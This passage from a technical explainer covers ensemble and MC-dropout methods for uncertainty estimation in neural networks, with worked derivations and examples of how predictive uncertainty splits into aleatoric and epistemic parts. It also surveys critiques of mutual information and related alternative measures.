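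The derivation shows that training optimizes $q$ within dropout's family, but that family may contain nothing close to the true posterior, so the result is weaker than people sometimes claim. Training also adjusts only $V$. The builder chooses $p$ in advance, and much of the later criticism starts from this.

### From random passes to a mean and a variance

To make a prediction, run the network $T$ times on the same input with fresh random choices. If the outputs are $\hat y_1,\ldots,\hat y_T$, the predictive mean and variance for a single numerical outcome are

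$$\bar y = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var} \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t^2 - \bar y^2.$$

The inverse precision $\tau^{-1}$ accounts for noise in the outcome, and the remaining terms are the variance of the predictions across passes. A deep ensemble's variance has the same two parts, but its members usually predict a separate noise variance for each input. With dropout, the noise variance is the same for every input unless the network also outputs a variance.

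The precision follows from matching the two weight penalties. Setting $\lambda = pl^2/(2\tau N)$ and rearranging gives

$$\tau = \frac{pl^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

Suppose a network keeps 95% of its units and has 500 training examples, a length-scale of 0.01 and a weight decay of $10^{-6}$. Then $\tau$ is 0.095 and the noise variance, $\tau^{-1}$, is about 10.5. If three passes predict 20, 22 and 24, their variance is about 2.7 and the total variance is about 13.2. Leaving out the noise variance would give a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 3.6.

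Using this formula to calculate $\tau$ from an existing network's weight decay can be misleading. The calculated $\tau$ is proportional to the square of $l$, so a length-scale ten times as large makes the noise variance a hundred times smaller, with no change to the network. In their regression benchmark, Gal and Ghahramani instead fixed $l$, searched for the $\tau$ with the best likelihood on validation data, and used the formula to set the weight decay. It's safer to check the noise variance against held-out outcomes than to derive it from a weight decay chosen for accuracy.

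In classification $\tau$ is simply 1, and the distributions over classes from the $T$ passes form the predicted mixture.

The passes can run in parallel as one batch. When dropout acts only before the last layer, the earlier layers give the same result every time, so they need to run only once per input. It's best to switch on the dropout layers alone, because putting the whole model into training mode also changes batch normalisation, which makes one input's prediction depend on the others in the batch.

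### The first experiments

Gal and Ghahramani's best-known illustration uses about 200 measurements of atmospheric CO2 from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record, then tested them well beyond it. None of the models continued the yearly cycle correctly. At a distant point, the network with ordinary dropout confidently predicted a value of 0 (on a normalised scale). MC dropout's mean was also wrong there, but its standard deviation was large enough to show that the prediction was unreliable.

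The estimated uncertainty far from the data depended on the nonlinearity. It increased with distance from the data for ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded for tanh units, whose output levels off. The tanh plot had to show eight standard deviations instead of two. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their figures but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

In another experiment, they rotated an image of the digit 1 and ran a digit classifier 100 times at each of twelve angles. As the image rotated, the predicted class changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. At the angles in between, the probability of the winning class varied from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across passes, so a single pass could look certain even when the passes disagreed.

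They also compared MC dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods, probabilistic backpropagation and an earlier form of variational inference, on ten regression datasets. MC dropout matched or beat both on every measure except the error on the yacht data. On Boston housing its log likelihood was −2.46 (higher is better), compared with −2.57 and −2.90 for the other two. Setting the dropout rate to zero gave −2.59, so dropout clearly contributed to the result, even though the rates were at most 5%. According to a note from October 2016, training ten times longer improved the scores considerably. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took their MC dropout figures from the shorter runs, so their comparison with deep ensembles understated how well MC dropout can perform.

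The last experiment was in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. A simulated agent moved around a plane looking for red circles and avoiding green ones. To choose each move, it ran one random dropout pass and took the action with the highest predicted value. This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. The agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by making occasional random moves took 175 batches. But the dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attributed to the agent still sampling random moves.

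### Why the spread need not shrink

Epistemic uncertainty should decrease as the model sees more data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the spread of a dropout network's predictions doesn't reliably do this. Their first result is that the trained network and its spread are the same whether the dataset contains one copy of each example or a thousand. This is because a dropout network minimises its average loss plus a penalty, and duplicating every example changes neither. A Bayesian posterior would treat each copy as further evidence and become narrower.

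They call this result somewhat contrived, and it does assume that the penalty stays the same. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the weight decay should fall as $N$ grows, which would change the trained weights. A second example doesn't depend on the weight decay. A linear network with $d$ units estimates the mean of some numbers by adding up the weights of the units it keeps. Its predictions have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation

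$$\sigma = |\mu|\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}.$$

With ten units and a 90% chance of keeping each, $\sigma$ is about 10.5% of $\mu$, however many numbers the network has seen. It also depends on where the temperature scale puts zero. If the average temperature is 20 degrees Celsius, $\sigma$ is 2.1 degrees. In kelvin, the same average is 293 and $\sigma$ is 31, although a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius. The standard error of an ordinary average depends instead on how much the measurements vary, and falls by a factor of ten with a hundred times as much data.

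This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays slightly more often, and uses dropout for Thompson sampling. On every turn, dropout has the same chance of zeroing all the units that estimate the better machine's value, so the agent keeps choosing the worse machine occasionally and its losses grow in proportion to the number of turns. With a sensible posterior, they would grow only logarithmically. In a harder exploration task, Osband and colleagues tuned both the dropout rate and how often the agent drew a new mask, and still found that dropout didn't scale to large versions of the task.

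Gal and Ghahramani's CO2 experiment, however, is some evidence that the choice of dropout rate can matter little after training. They trained tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and the uncertainties differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) explains that the spread of the predictions depends on both the weights and the dropout rate. Smaller weights reduce the spread, so training can partly compensate for a poorly chosen rate. But the weights can't shrink to zero and still fit the data, so some spread always remains if the rate is fixed.

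Their reply to the objection is that the rate must change with the data. One can try several rates and keep the one with the best likelihood on validation data, but this means retraining the network each time, and the number of combinations grows exponentially if each layer has its own rate. Concrete dropout learns the rates during training instead. Write $r = 1-p$ for the probability of dropping a unit. For a layer with $K$ units, the KL penalty is then proportional to

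$$\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\|V\|^2 - K\,H(r),$$

where $H(r)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $r$. The entropy is greatest at $r = 0.5$, so this term pushes the rate towards one half, more strongly in larger layers. The full objective divides the penalty by $N$. As the data grow, the penalty matters less, and the pressure to fit the data pushes the rate towards zero.

A difficulty is that gradient methods can't adjust a rate through all-or-nothing choices. Gal and colleagues replace each choice with a number between 0 and 1,

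$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big(\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big)\right),$$

where $u$ is a uniform random number and $t$ is a small constant called the temperature. Here a value near 1 means that the unit is dropped. With $r = 0.1$ and $t = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.95$ gives 0.999 and $u = 0.5$ gives practically zero. The formula changes smoothly with $r$, so ordinary training can learn the rate along with the weights.

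Gal and colleagues tested learned dropout rates on a straight line with added noise of standard deviation 1. With ten data points, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, they were between 0.2 and 0.4. As the data grew, the epistemic part of the uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value. These results counter the claim that dropout can't respond to the amount of data, though a rate of at least 0.2 is high for a straight line fitted to 10,000 points. Osband and colleagues concede that learning the rate improves the approximation in the limit, but note that there is no guarantee of how fast.

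A fixed dropout rate can still help rank inputs, for example to find the scans with the largest spread, but it's a poor basis for deciding whether collecting more data has reduced the epistemic uncertainty.

### Adding random functions to the members

Osband and colleagues also criticise ordinary ensembles. In a small test with eleven evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1, the outcome was 5 at the last point and 0 at the others. An ensemble of networks with different random starting weights fitted these points exactly and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere, even far outside that range. Bagging added uncertainty on the right, because some bootstrap samples omitted the outcome of 5, but not on the left, where every sample contained only zeros.

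They give each member a second network with fixed random weights, called a prior function. Member $k$ predicts the sum $f_k(x) + p_k(x)$, where training adjusts only $f_k$. Near the training data, training makes $f_k$ cancel the differences between the random functions. Far from the data, it does not force this cancellation, so the members disagree. For linear models with Gaussian noise, also adding suitable noise to the training outcomes gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and the builder has to choose how large the random functions should be.

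This method still trains a full set of members. An epinet gets a similar effect from a small addition to one network. It takes the features $\phi(x)$ that the main network has computed, together with a random vector $z$, and adds a correction to the output:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma(\phi(x), z).$$

Here $\mu$ is the main network's output and $\sigma$ is the epinet, part of which is a fixed random function. Training draws many values of $z$ and fits the data with all of them. At prediction time, each new $z$ gives another member and requires only one pass through the small epinet. The members all rely on the same features, though, so if the main network has discarded an important detail of the scan, no choice of $z$ can recover it.

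### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, let the members share one weight matrix per layer and give each member two vectors of its own. The weights of member $i$ are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. In effect $r_i$ rescales the layer's inputs and $s_i$ rescales its outputs, so the computer never has to build $W_i$.

For a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, $M$ members need $mn + M(m+n)$ parameters instead of $Mmn$. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and four members, that is about 1.01 million instead of 4 million. Separate biases for each member add a little more. In *TabM* (2024), which uses the method for tabular data, each extra member adds $3d$ parameters to a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs. Wen and colleagues report that four members of a ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, need 10% more parameters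 than one network, whereas four separate networks need 300% more.

At prediction time the input still goes through the network once for each member, so $M$ members need about $M$ times as many multiplications as a single network. But all the members can run in one batch, which saves time if the hardware has spare capacity. Wen and colleagues measured a threefold speedup over four separate networks. During training, if the members split each batch between them, each one trains on only a fraction of the data at each step. Giving every member all the data requires a larger batch.

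The starting values of the two vectors affect performance, so *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares values close to 1 with random choices of +1 and −1. If all the vectors start close to 1, the members begin as nearly the same network. The paper also gives each member its own batch normalisation layers.

Wen and colleagues reported accuracy and uncertainty estimates competitive with those of ordinary ensembles. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, measured disagreement between the members directly and found very little. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images, heavily corrupted images and SVHN house numbers. Disagreement in the table below is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the members' predictions.

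| Method | Neg. log likelihood, clean images | Disagreement, clean | Disagreement, corrupted | Disagreement, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.237 | – | – | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| MC dropout | 0.210 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's members disagreed less than a third as much on house numbers as the deep ensemble's members did on ordinary test images. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members almost never predicted different classes, and their weights were nearly identical.

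Zamyatin and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the sets of weights available to separate networks. I think that argument is weak on its own, since a small set of weights can still contain very different functions, and flipping the signs of a few inputs is enough to change a network drastically. The measurements are more convincing, but they come from fairly small networks trained for 75 epochs (passes through the data), while Wen and colleagues trained wider and deeper networks for 250 to 375 epochs. Wen and colleagues also analyzed diversity, but Zamyatin and colleagues note that Wen and colleagues didn't report the Jensen-Shannon divergence in their benchmark, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

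### Snapshots and adapters

A training run passes through many sets of weights, and saving some of them provides ensemble members without extra training. Wen and colleagues describe the snapshot ensemble, which raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles. Raising the rate pushes the network away from its current solution so that it can settle into another as the rate falls. The builder saves a copy at the end of every cycle. Storing $M$ copies and predicting with them still takes as much memory and computation as using $M$ separately trained networks. The cycles can also conflict with the learning-rate schedule a model needs. Wen and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, whose learning rate has to warm up and then decline steadily.

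Without cyclic learning rates, Fort and colleagues' snapshots disagreed only about 40% as much as independent networks did on unfamiliar images. The cycles are an attempt to recover some of the missing disagreement.

For a large pretrained model, even one extra copy may be too expensive. Low-rank adapters leave the pretrained weights alone and learn a small correction to each chosen matrix,

$$W_i = W + B_i A_i,$$

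where $B_i$ has only $k$ columns and $A_i$ only $k$ rows. With $k = 8$, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. Five adapters therefore add about 2% to the storage for that matrix. A builder makes an ensemble by training several adapters on the same task with different seeds. Each training run still has to pass data through the whole model, and so does each prediction, so the savings are mostly in memory.

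The adapters share everything the model learned before fine-tuning. If the pretrained model learned something false about a rare disease, and the fine-tuning data don't cover that disease, all five adapters will probably repeat the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' formula for language models that share part of a training run implies that an ensemble loses about 85% of its spread when its members share 99% of the run. They fitted the formula to members that continued the same training, so it's only a rough guide to fine-tuning on a new task.

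Builders can also train a few separate networks and get several members from each. Three networks with 20 dropout passes each give 60 predicted distributions, though these are far from 60 independent predictions. Recording which network each pass came from lets the builder split the total variance into the average variance within a network and the variance between the three networks' means, and so see how much the additional training runs contributed.

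### Distillation

Distillation moves the cost from prediction to training, because the builder must train a full ensemble (the teachers) before the student. The usual loss is the cross-entropy between the teachers' predictions and the student's prediction $s$. Showing the student each teacher separately doesn't preserve their differences, because

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\Big(-\sum_y p_m(y)\log s(y)\Big) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log s(y).$$

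The left side is the average loss against the individual teachers, and the right side is the loss against their average. They are equal, so the best possible student predicts $\bar p$ either way.

Malinin and colleagues' ensemble distribution distillation keeps the differences by changing both the output and the loss. The student outputs the parameters $\alpha(x)$ of a Dirichlet distribution, and training maximises

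$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log \mathrm{Dir}\big(p_m(x);\,\alpha(x)\big).$$

This measures how probable the teachers' predictions are under the student's distribution, so the Dirichlet is narrow when the teachers agree and wide when they disagree. One pass through the student then gives both the average prediction and the spread. The Dirichlet can still have the wrong shape. If half the teachers predict 20% and half predict 60%, the two-outcome Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has a single peak at 33%, which no teacher predicted.

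*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) describes another approach, in which each member of a BatchEnsemble student learns from a different teacher. The student then keeps a separate prediction for each teacher and doesn't assume a particular shape for the mixture. But its members can't differ much if they behave like those that Zamyatin and colleagues measured.

In both approaches, the student sees few examples of disagreement on the training set, because teachers that have all fitted that set usually agree on it. The student may then fail to reproduce the wide spread that the teachers would show on an unfamiliar input. A builder should compare the student's spread with the teachers' on new inputs before discarding the teachers.

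### Counting what a cheap ensemble is worth

The table compares the approximate costs of getting $M$ members.

| Method | Storage | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $M$ networks | $M$ runs | $M$ passes |
| MC dropout | 1 network | 1 run | $M$ passes |
| Epinet | 1 network and a small addition | 1 run | 1 pass and $M$ small ones |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 network and small vectors | 1 run, with larger batches | $M$ passes in one batch |
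| Snapshots | $M$ networks | 1 run | $M$ passes |
| Low-rank adapters | 1 network and $M$ small corrections | $M$ fine-tuning runs | $M$ passes |
| Distribution distillation | 1 network | $M$ runs and the student's | 1 pass |

The number of members is a poor measure of an ensemble when the members are nearly the same. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, propose counting how many independently trained networks would give the same log likelihood as the ensemble. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ImageNet results, for example, two networks had a negative log likelihood of 0.867 and three had 0.836. A method that took less computation to train and scored 0.85 would count as about two and a half networks, even if it used fifty forward passes.

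This idea can be applied to Zamyatin and colleagues' clean images, where MC dropout achieved 32% of the deep ensemble's improvement over a single network and BatchEnsemble achieved 8%. A second independent network normally provides about half of that improvement or more, so both methods were equivalent to fewer than two independent networks. The comparisons are rough, because Ashukha and colleagues first adjust each method's overall level of confidence, and these figures don't include that adjustment.

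Likelihood measures only the averaged prediction, so it can undervalue a method whose members disagree usefully. On the same images, MC dropout had 59% of the deep ensemble's disagreement and BatchEnsemble had only 5%. MC dropout's share of the deep ensemble's improvement in likelihood was much smaller than 59%. Someone who wants a warning signal should compare methods on disagreement as well as likelihood, then check that disagreement rises on the inputs the model gets wrong.

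### Why repeated sampling from a language model isn't an ensemble

A language model can give different answers to the same question, but they are all samples from one predicted distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible response to the prompt. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of this distribution but no information about what a differently trained model would predict, so ten answers from one model are not equivalent to ten ensemble members.

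Repeated answers therefore can't separate an ambiguous scan from a gap in the model's knowledge, just as a single prediction of 50% can't. Treating each answer as an ensemble member is worse, because an answer then counts as a prediction with a probability of 1. Every member has zero entropy, so the formulas attribute all the uncertainty to a lack of knowledge. If someone repeatedly asked the model to pick heads or tails at random, the formulas would give one bit of epistemic uncertainty for a fair coin.

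Sampling can still estimate total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues include two methods for this in the *probly* library. Semantic entropy groups responses that have the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, so different wordings of one answer don't count as uncertainty. Spectral entropy computes a related quantity from numerical representations of the responses. To split these totals into aleatoric and epistemic parts, the library needs another technique, input clarification.

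An ensemble of language models needs members with different weights, such as separately trained adapters, so that each member has its own distribution over answers. When the possible answers are short and few, the builder can read their probabilities directly from each member. Longer answers require several samples from every member, and with too few samples, members can seem to disagree when they don't. If two members both give "cast" a probability of 50%, and the builder draws ten answers from each, the frequencies of "cast" in the two sets will typically differ by about 20 percentage points. Drawing two sets of answers from the same member shows how much of the apparent disagreement is sampling noise.

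## Turning the members' predictions into uncertainty numbers

Simple arithmetic turns the members' predictions for an input into estimates of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The arithmetic is the same whether the members are separately trained networks, dropout passes or adapters. Researchers accept the algebra but disagree about whether the part labelled epistemic measures a lack of knowledge.

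### How the entropy splits

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p$. Since $\bar p(y)$ is the mean of the members' probabilities $p_m(y)$, we can write that entropy as a sum over members:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\log \bar p(y).$$

The members' average entropy is the same sum with $\log p_m(y)$ in place of $\log \bar p(y)$. Subtracting it leaves

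$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\log\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The epistemic estimate is the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the averaged prediction. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the epistemic estimate is zero exactly when all the members make the same prediction.

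This difference is also the mutual information between the outcome and the member. Suppose someone picks a member at random and draws an outcome from its predicted distribution. An observer who doesn't know which member was picked has uncertainty $H(\bar p)$ about the outcome. Learning which member it was reduces this uncertainty, on average, to the members' mean entropy, and the mutual information is the size of the reduction. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) trace this use of the split to 2011 work by Houlsby and colleagues on active learning, the task of choosing which inputs to label. For a finite ensemble, the same quantity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which was used earlier to compare deep ensembles with ensembles that need less compute.

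### Four members, step by step

Suppose four members predict the probability of a cast as 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the averaged prediction is 0.6. The values below use natural logarithms, so entropy is in nats (one bit is about 0.693 nats).

| Member's probability of a cast | Member's entropy | KL divergence to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
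| 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.184 |
| Mean of the column | 0.560 | 0.113 |

The entropy of 0.6 is 0.673, which equals 0.560 + 0.113. The aleatoric estimate, 0.560, is 83% of the total. The last column shows that the members at 0.9 and 0.3 account for about nine tenths of the disagreement.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define a disagreement score as the sum of these KL divergences rather than their average, so it equals $M$ times the mutual information, or 0.452 here. Ten members with the same average divergence would score 1.13, so the sum is a poor way to compare ensembles of different sizes.

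Two more ensembles show the extremes.

| Members | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.673 | 0.560 | 0.113 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The combined prediction should average the members' probabilities, not the raw scores that go into the softmax. With two members at 0.999 and 0.5, averaging the raw scores gives a combined prediction of 0.969, whose entropy is 0.137. The members' average entropy is 0.351, so subtracting it to get the epistemic uncertainty gives −0.21. With averaged probabilities, this difference can't be negative, apart from rounding errors. Code also has to treat $0 \log 0$ as zero, since a very confident network can output a probability that the computer rounds to exactly zero.

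### Brier entropy

Entropy isn't the only measure that splits this way. Any concave function of the prediction will do, because its value at the average is never lower than the average of its values. Ahdritz and colleagues name Brier entropy as an alternative. For two outcomes, scaled so that its maximum is 1, it is $4p(1-p)$. The four members have Brier entropies of 0.36, 0.84, 1 and 0.84, and the averaged prediction has 0.96, so

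$$0.96 = 0.76 + 0.20.$$

The epistemic part is four times the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.05. For more than two outcomes, one can use $1-\sum_y p(y)^2$, and the epistemic part is then the sum of the variances for each class. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) keeps the classes separate instead of adding them up. This can give more detail than a single total. For example, if every member gives "no treatment" a probability of 0.2 but they disagree about whether the patient needs a cast or a splint, the epistemic uncertainty is zero for "no treatment" and positive for the other two classes.

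Shannon and Brier entropy can rank inputs differently. Take one scan for which two members predict 40% and 60%, and another for which they predict 1% and 11%. The Brier version gives the first scan four times as much epistemic uncertainty (0.04 against 0.01). The Shannon version gives the second scan more (0.026 nats against 0.020). When the members are close together, mutual information is approximately

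$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \frac{\text{variance of } p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)},$$

so the same spread counts for more when one of the outcomes is improbable. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves a result of this form for Bayesian models with plenty of data. For the four members above, the approximation gives 0.104, compared with the exact 0.113. Someone screening for a rare disease may well want to treat 1% and 11% as a serious disagreement, and the choice between the two measures then affects which patients get a second look.

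### Variance in regression

For numerical outcomes, the law of total variance splits the ensemble's variance into two parts. The average of the members' variances is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of their means is the epistemic estimate. If three members predict means of 2, 3 and 4 with variances of 1, 1 and 4, the aleatoric estimate is 2, the epistemic estimate is about 0.67 and the total is about 2.67. These values are in squared units. The corresponding standard deviations don't add up in the same way, since they are about 1.41 and 0.82 for the parts but 1.63 for the total.

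The epistemic part depends only on the members' means. If two members both predict a mean of 3 but one gives a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 9, the epistemic estimate is zero, although they disagree strongly about how far the outcome might be from 3. Mutual information would be positive here. But the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no simple formula, so the builder has to estimate it by sampling or numerical integration. Entropy for continuous outcomes also changes with the unit of measurement and can be negative; for example, a Gaussian with variance 0.01 has an entropy of −0.88 nats. Mutual information is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the unit because a change of units shifts both entropies equally.

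### What a small ensemble does to the estimates

With $M$ members, the epistemic estimate can't exceed $\log M$, because the mutual information can't be larger than the uncertainty about which member made the prediction. This limit has no effect with two outcomes, since the total can't exceed $\log 2$, but it can matter a great deal with a thousand classes. If five members are each certain of a different class, the epistemic estimate is $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, while a thousand members that each chose a different class with certainty would give $\log 1000$, or 6.91 nats.

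Even far from the limit, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is too low on average. Suppose a training procedure produces networks that are equally likely to predict 0.9 or 0.1 for a scan. A very large ensemble would give an estimate of 0.368. Two members agree half the time, which gives zero, so their average estimate is 0.184. The average rises to 0.281 for four members and 0.335 for ten, or 76% and 91% of the full value. The aleatoric estimate is unbiased because each member's entropy is a random draw from the entropies the procedure produces. The epistemic estimate is too low only because the entropy of the averaged prediction is too low on average.

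The Brier version is a variance, so for independent members its expected value is exactly $(M-1)/M$ times the true value. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' correction removes this bias. In the four-member example, it raises the epistemic estimate from 0.20 to 0.267. But adding this to the aleatoric 0.76 gives a total of 1.03, which is above the maximum Brier entropy of 1. An estimator that is right on average can still give an impossible value for a single input, so the correction is more useful for averages over a dataset than for one patient's scan.

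*Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) studies a related problem in weather forecasting, using a logarithmic score that estimates a forecast distribution from the ensemble's members. Under the standard score, forecasts built from simple climate records did better than physical simulations, which had fewer members. After correcting for ensemble size, the physical simulations scored better on average.

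Averaging some of the predictions before splitting the uncertainty causes a related bias. Suppose the four members are dropout passes from two networks, with predictions of 0.9 and 0.7 from one and 0.5 and 0.3 from the other. Averaging within each network leaves predictions of 0.8 and 0.4, which give an epistemic estimate of 0.086 instead of 0.113. The missing 0.027 is the disagreement within the networks, which now counts as aleatoric. This additive relationship is the chain rule of mutual information, and *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) uses it to study ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. When the members were random forests, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as each forest gained more trees, because each forest averaged away most of its internal disagreement and the forests came to make similar predictions.

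### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues list properties that they think an uncertainty measure should have and argue that mutual information lacks several of them. One of their examples compares two beliefs about a coin. The first person considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally plausible, a common way to represent complete ignorance. The mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits of uncertainty count as aleatoric. The second person believes that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal chances. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the maximum, even though this person has ruled out every bias except 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

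These values make sense as measures of how much uncertainty about the outcome would disappear with perfect knowledge of the coin. The second person would have no uncertainty left after learning which coin it is. The first would usually learn that the coin is biased but still random, and would remain partly uncertain about the next toss. The objection is strong against reading the number as how much the model doesn't know, but weaker against reading it as how much the prediction could improve. Switching to variance doesn't avoid the objection, because the variance of the probabilities is also larger for the second person, by a factor of three.

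Variance does avoid another of their objections. They argue that epistemic uncertainty shouldn't change when a belief shifts without changing shape, but mutual information does change. In their example, an even spread of belief moves from the range 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85, and they report that the mutual information doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 bits. Integrating the entropy directly gives a smaller increase, from 0.039 to only 0.043 bits. The effect is much larger near 0 or 1, as the scans at 40% and 60% and at 1% and 11% showed. Whether it's a defect depends on whether a gap of ten percentage points should count the same everywhere.

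They also claim that mutual information can fail to grow when the belief spreads out around an unchanged average. This seems to be a mistake. Entropy is concave, so spreading the members out around the same average lowers their mean entropy. The total, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction, stays the same, so the mutual information must rise. Their example changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the property. A similar objection to the total is correct, because the total doesn't respond to the spread at all.

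Their most practical criticism is that the aleatoric estimate can be too high or too low when the members' beliefs are wrong, because it averages the entropy over those beliefs. In the four-member example, the estimate is 0.560, but the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.325 if the true probability of a cast is 0.9, and 0.693 if it's 0.5. More training data shouldn't change the true value. But when Wimmer and colleagues trained on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of four experiments. The estimate counted much of an undertrained ensemble's uncertainty as noise in the data, although that uncertainty was largely a lack of knowledge.

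Wimmer and colleagues tested deep ensembles and Laplace approximations, which sample members from a Gaussian fitted around one trained network. In most of the experiments with noisier data, the epistemic estimates stayed very low, even when the images shrank to 3 by 3 pixels and accuracy collapsed. Both kinds of ensemble used the same formula, but differences between their members led to different splits of the uncertainty. When classifiers trained on rectangles received irregular polygons, the Laplace members raised almost only the epistemic estimate, while the deep ensemble raised the aleatoric estimate too.

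These results also cast doubt on treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic parts. A model has no information at the start of learning, so an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If the two share a scale and the parts must sum to the total, the aleatoric part has to be zero, even for a fair coin. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the total minus an ideal epistemic measure would be, at best, a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy split avoids this contradiction only because its epistemic part doesn't start at the maximum.

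Mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and likelihood are well specified (*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, 2025). An ensemble has no explicit prior to check, so it is harder to tell when its estimate should be right.

### Comparing the members with one another

A different criticism is that mutual information compares every member with the averaged prediction, as if the average were the truth. In the ensemble at 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, the average is 0.5, which no member considers remotely plausible. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, argue that any member might be the true model, so each one should be compared with all the others:

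$$K = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_m\sum_{j}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,p_j).$$

This pairwise measure equals the mutual information plus the average KL divergence in the reverse direction, from the averaged prediction to each member. For the members at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the reverse divergences are 0.311, 0.023, 0.020 and 0.192, with a mean of 0.137. The pairwise epistemic uncertainty is therefore 0.113 + 0.137 = 0.250. The aleatoric estimate is still 0.560, so the new total is 0.810. This exceeds 0.693, the maximum entropy for two outcomes, so the total is no longer the entropy of any prediction.

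The pairwise measure is very sensitive to extreme predictions. For the members at 0.99 and 0.01, it is 2.25. If they move to 0.9999 and 0.0001, it roughly doubles to 4.60, while the mutual information only rises from 0.637 to 0.692. If one member assigns zero probability to an outcome that another considers possible, the pairwise measure is infinite. Code usually prevents this by setting a small minimum probability, but the result then depends on the minimum the programmer chose.

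Schweighofer and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty to distinguish ordinary ImageNet photographs from unfamiliar or misleading ones. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen unusual image received a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one. The pairwise measure scored better in seven of eight comparisons. With MC dropout, it raised the score from 0.682 to 0.720 on unfamiliar images. With an ensemble of different pretrained models, which had the most varied members, the score rose only from 0.717 to 0.718 on unfamiliar images and fell from 0.890 to 0.880 on misleading ones. The largest gain, from 0.694 to 0.813, was on misleading images with an ensemble whose members differed only in their last layer. So the pairwise measure may help most when the members are too similar.

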